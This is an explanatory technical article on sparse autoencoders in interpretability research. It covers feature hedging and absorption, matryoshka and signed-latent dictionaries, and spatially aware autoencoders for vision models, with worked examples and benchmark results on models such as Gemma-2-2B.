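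On activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND beat every method it was compared with in sparse probing and RAVEL. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents detect a known concept. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, without altering others. In sparse probing, BeFOND matched Google's published autoencoders after training on about 6 million tokens, while the autoencoders were trained on 8 billion. This compares data, not computing time, and a search takes more computation per token.

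BeFOND's posterior is still factorised, so, as with the earthquake and the truck, it can't express that exactly one of two explanations is true.

### Hedging and absorption

Correlations between concepts cause further errors in the dictionary. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when an autoencoder has too few latents. Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent, d₁ stands for "city", and d₂ stands for whatever distinguishes New York from other cities. The activation is d₁ in the 30% of the data about other cities, d₁ + d₂ in the 10% about New York, and zero in the rest.

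If the latent's direction is exactly d₁, it reconstructs the other cities perfectly and misses d₂ whenever New York comes up, for an average squared error of 0.10. The direction with the lowest error is

0.96·d₁ + 0.29·d₂,

which reduces the average to 0.07. Training therefore mixes some "New York" into the "city" latent. This is feature hedging: the latent represents two concepts imperfectly because that costs less than representing one perfectly. Correlation between the two thermometers only blurred the division of credit, but here it changes what the network learns.

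Chanin and his co-authors trained autoencoders with one latent on pairs of artificial concepts. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When one concept occurred only with the other, the latent mixed them, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't help. A positive correlation also caused mixing, but a strong enough penalty prevented it. With a negative correlation, the latent contained a negative amount of the second concept, whatever the penalty. Adding a second latent solved the problem for both positive and negative correlations.

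A second latent doesn't solve the problem for cities, because New York is always a city. If the two latents have directions d₁ and d₂, both are active for New York, and the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent has direction d₃ instead, it can reproduce New York without the first, and the penalty is 1.41λ. The "city" latent is then active for every city except New York. Chanin et al. described this effect, called feature absorption, in 2024.

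| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | reconstruction error | sparsity penalty |
| Relation between the concepts | any correlation | one implies the other |
| Gets worse with | a narrower dictionary | a wider dictionary |
| Effect on the "city" latent | it contains some "New York" | it is silent for New York |

A better search wouldn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains d₁ and d₃, sparse coding also leaves "city" at zero for New York, because "New York" already accounts for the whole activation. This removes a true activation through the same competition that removed false ones in the earlier example.

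Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and his co-authors measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones learned, the old latents' directions should shift away from those parts. They measured this shift along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift along random ones. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't disappear even with 65,536.

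In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most had responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly in such links. The theory predicts this kind of pair, with one general latent and one specific latent.

### Balancing the two errors

Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wider ones, so changing the width reduces one but increases the other. Matryoshka autoencoders have a similar trade-off. They train nested groups of latents, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on, and each group must reconstruct the activation by itself. A "city" latent in the first group can't easily stop firing on New York when a later latent represents New York specifically, because the first group has to reconstruct the activation without that later latent. This reduces absorption. But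 the first group is in effect a very narrow dictionary, so there is more hedging.

Hedging adds some of the "New York" direction to the encoder weights of the "city" latent, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and his co-authors therefore adjust how much each group's error counts in training, so that the two effects roughly cancel. This worked almost perfectly in an artificial example with one general concept and three equally common specific ones. When the specific concepts differed in frequency, no single setting was right for all three.

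On Gemma-2-2B, the best setting gave each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. It scored higher than an ordinary autoencoder and a standard matryoshka autoencoder on sparse probing and on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's latents makes only that concept harder to detect. Spurious concept removal should test much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, but different settings scored best on it, and the researchers don't fully understand why. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later audit questioned the reliability of targeted probe perturbation and spurious concept removal, so the improvement in sparse probing is better evidence.

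*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another effect of overlapping directions. As directions become more similar, the best sparse code becomes unstable and hard for a shallow encoder to approximate, and many latents never activate. The proposed method, AEN-SAE, reduces the number of unused latents but does not eliminate them.

### Opposite concepts

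Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a dictionary needs separate latents for "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", even if these concepts lie in opposite directions. Wieciech et al. let a latent take either sign and keep it inactive near zero. If a fraction p of all concepts belong to opposite pairs, the number of latents needed falls to 1 − p/2 times the original number, so it halves only if every concept has an opposite.

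They nevertheless compared a dictionary of 16,384 signed latents with one of 32,768 ordinary latents, at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 64 latents active on average, the smaller dictionary explained about as much of the variance in the activations as the larger one, from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more. Its share of unused latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

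The second result partly explains the first. At one of the six places, about 73% of the ordinary latents were unused at a comparable level of performance, which left about 8,800 in use. Nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were in use, so the signed dictionary had more working latents despite being nominally smaller.

In a blinded audit, few signed latents had two sides that could be described as opposites. One latent had the name of an organisation, Parent Revolution, on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. The two sides often seem to share a direction because it saves space. This makes a signed latent harder to label, since it may need two unrelated descriptions.

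### Concepts that extend over neighbouring patches

The loss function also assumes that the code of one token is independent of its neighbours' codes, because it adds up a separate penalty for each activation. Mencattini and colleagues examine this assumption in vision models, which divide an image into small patches and compute an activation for each. Shuffling the patches of an image would not change the loss. But an object usually covers several adjacent patches, and a nearby tree is evidence that an ambiguous green patch shows leaves and not grass. Ordinary autoencoders do not use this evidence and often split a concept across latents, so that different latents respond to different parts of the same lawn.

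Their method, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. It estimates the first part from the surrounding patches and penalises differences between neighbours. The second part describes whatever remains, such as edges and small objects. The correlation between neighbouring patches is real, unlike the one between earthquakes and trucks in the complementary prior. The researchers confirmed that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same image do.

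Tests of Spatial-SAE used artificial images with known concepts and four ways of making the codes sparse, with 300 comparisons for each. Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts more accurately in every comparison for three of the four, and in 85% of comparisons for the fourth. Its reconstruction was worse in every comparison for three of the four.

Mencattini and colleagues measured how well the best latent for each kind of object detected it in photographs, as a percentage of the performance of a detector trained with labels. In one version, this rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Automated ratings of the latents' coherence also improved. Most of the loss in reconstruction came from fine detail that varied from patch to patch. The evidence so far concerns images, but they cite similar criticism of language model autoencoders for ignoring the order of tokens in a text.

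### What the latents can still do

These faults may help explain why sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts in two studies that Chanin and his co-authors cite, and at steering a model's behaviour in one of them. For detection, the simpler method is usually a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of one concept. Researchers must choose that concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that responded to abstract ideas across several languages, and others related to deception, bias and dangerous content.

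Better inference can also make dictionaries learned without labels competitive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues combined a learned dictionary with a separate search for each activation. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, this was the only method without labels that detected concepts better than a probe on the original activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it also beat one common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets they tried.

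Interventions show that a direction affects the model and doesn't merely accompany a concept. Wieciech and colleagues changed signed latents and found that a single one could push the model's output in two opposite ways. Pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions did this less well. Most of the signed latents had no opposition between their two sides that could be named, so a latent can reliably control the output even if nobody can describe it neatly.

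A latent with the wrong direction can also be a good detector. The "New York" latent responds whenever New York comes up, although its direction, d₃, also includes "city". The "city" latent is less reliable. It may activate only on texts about cities, but it misses every mention of New York, so using it to count mentions of cities would leave those out.
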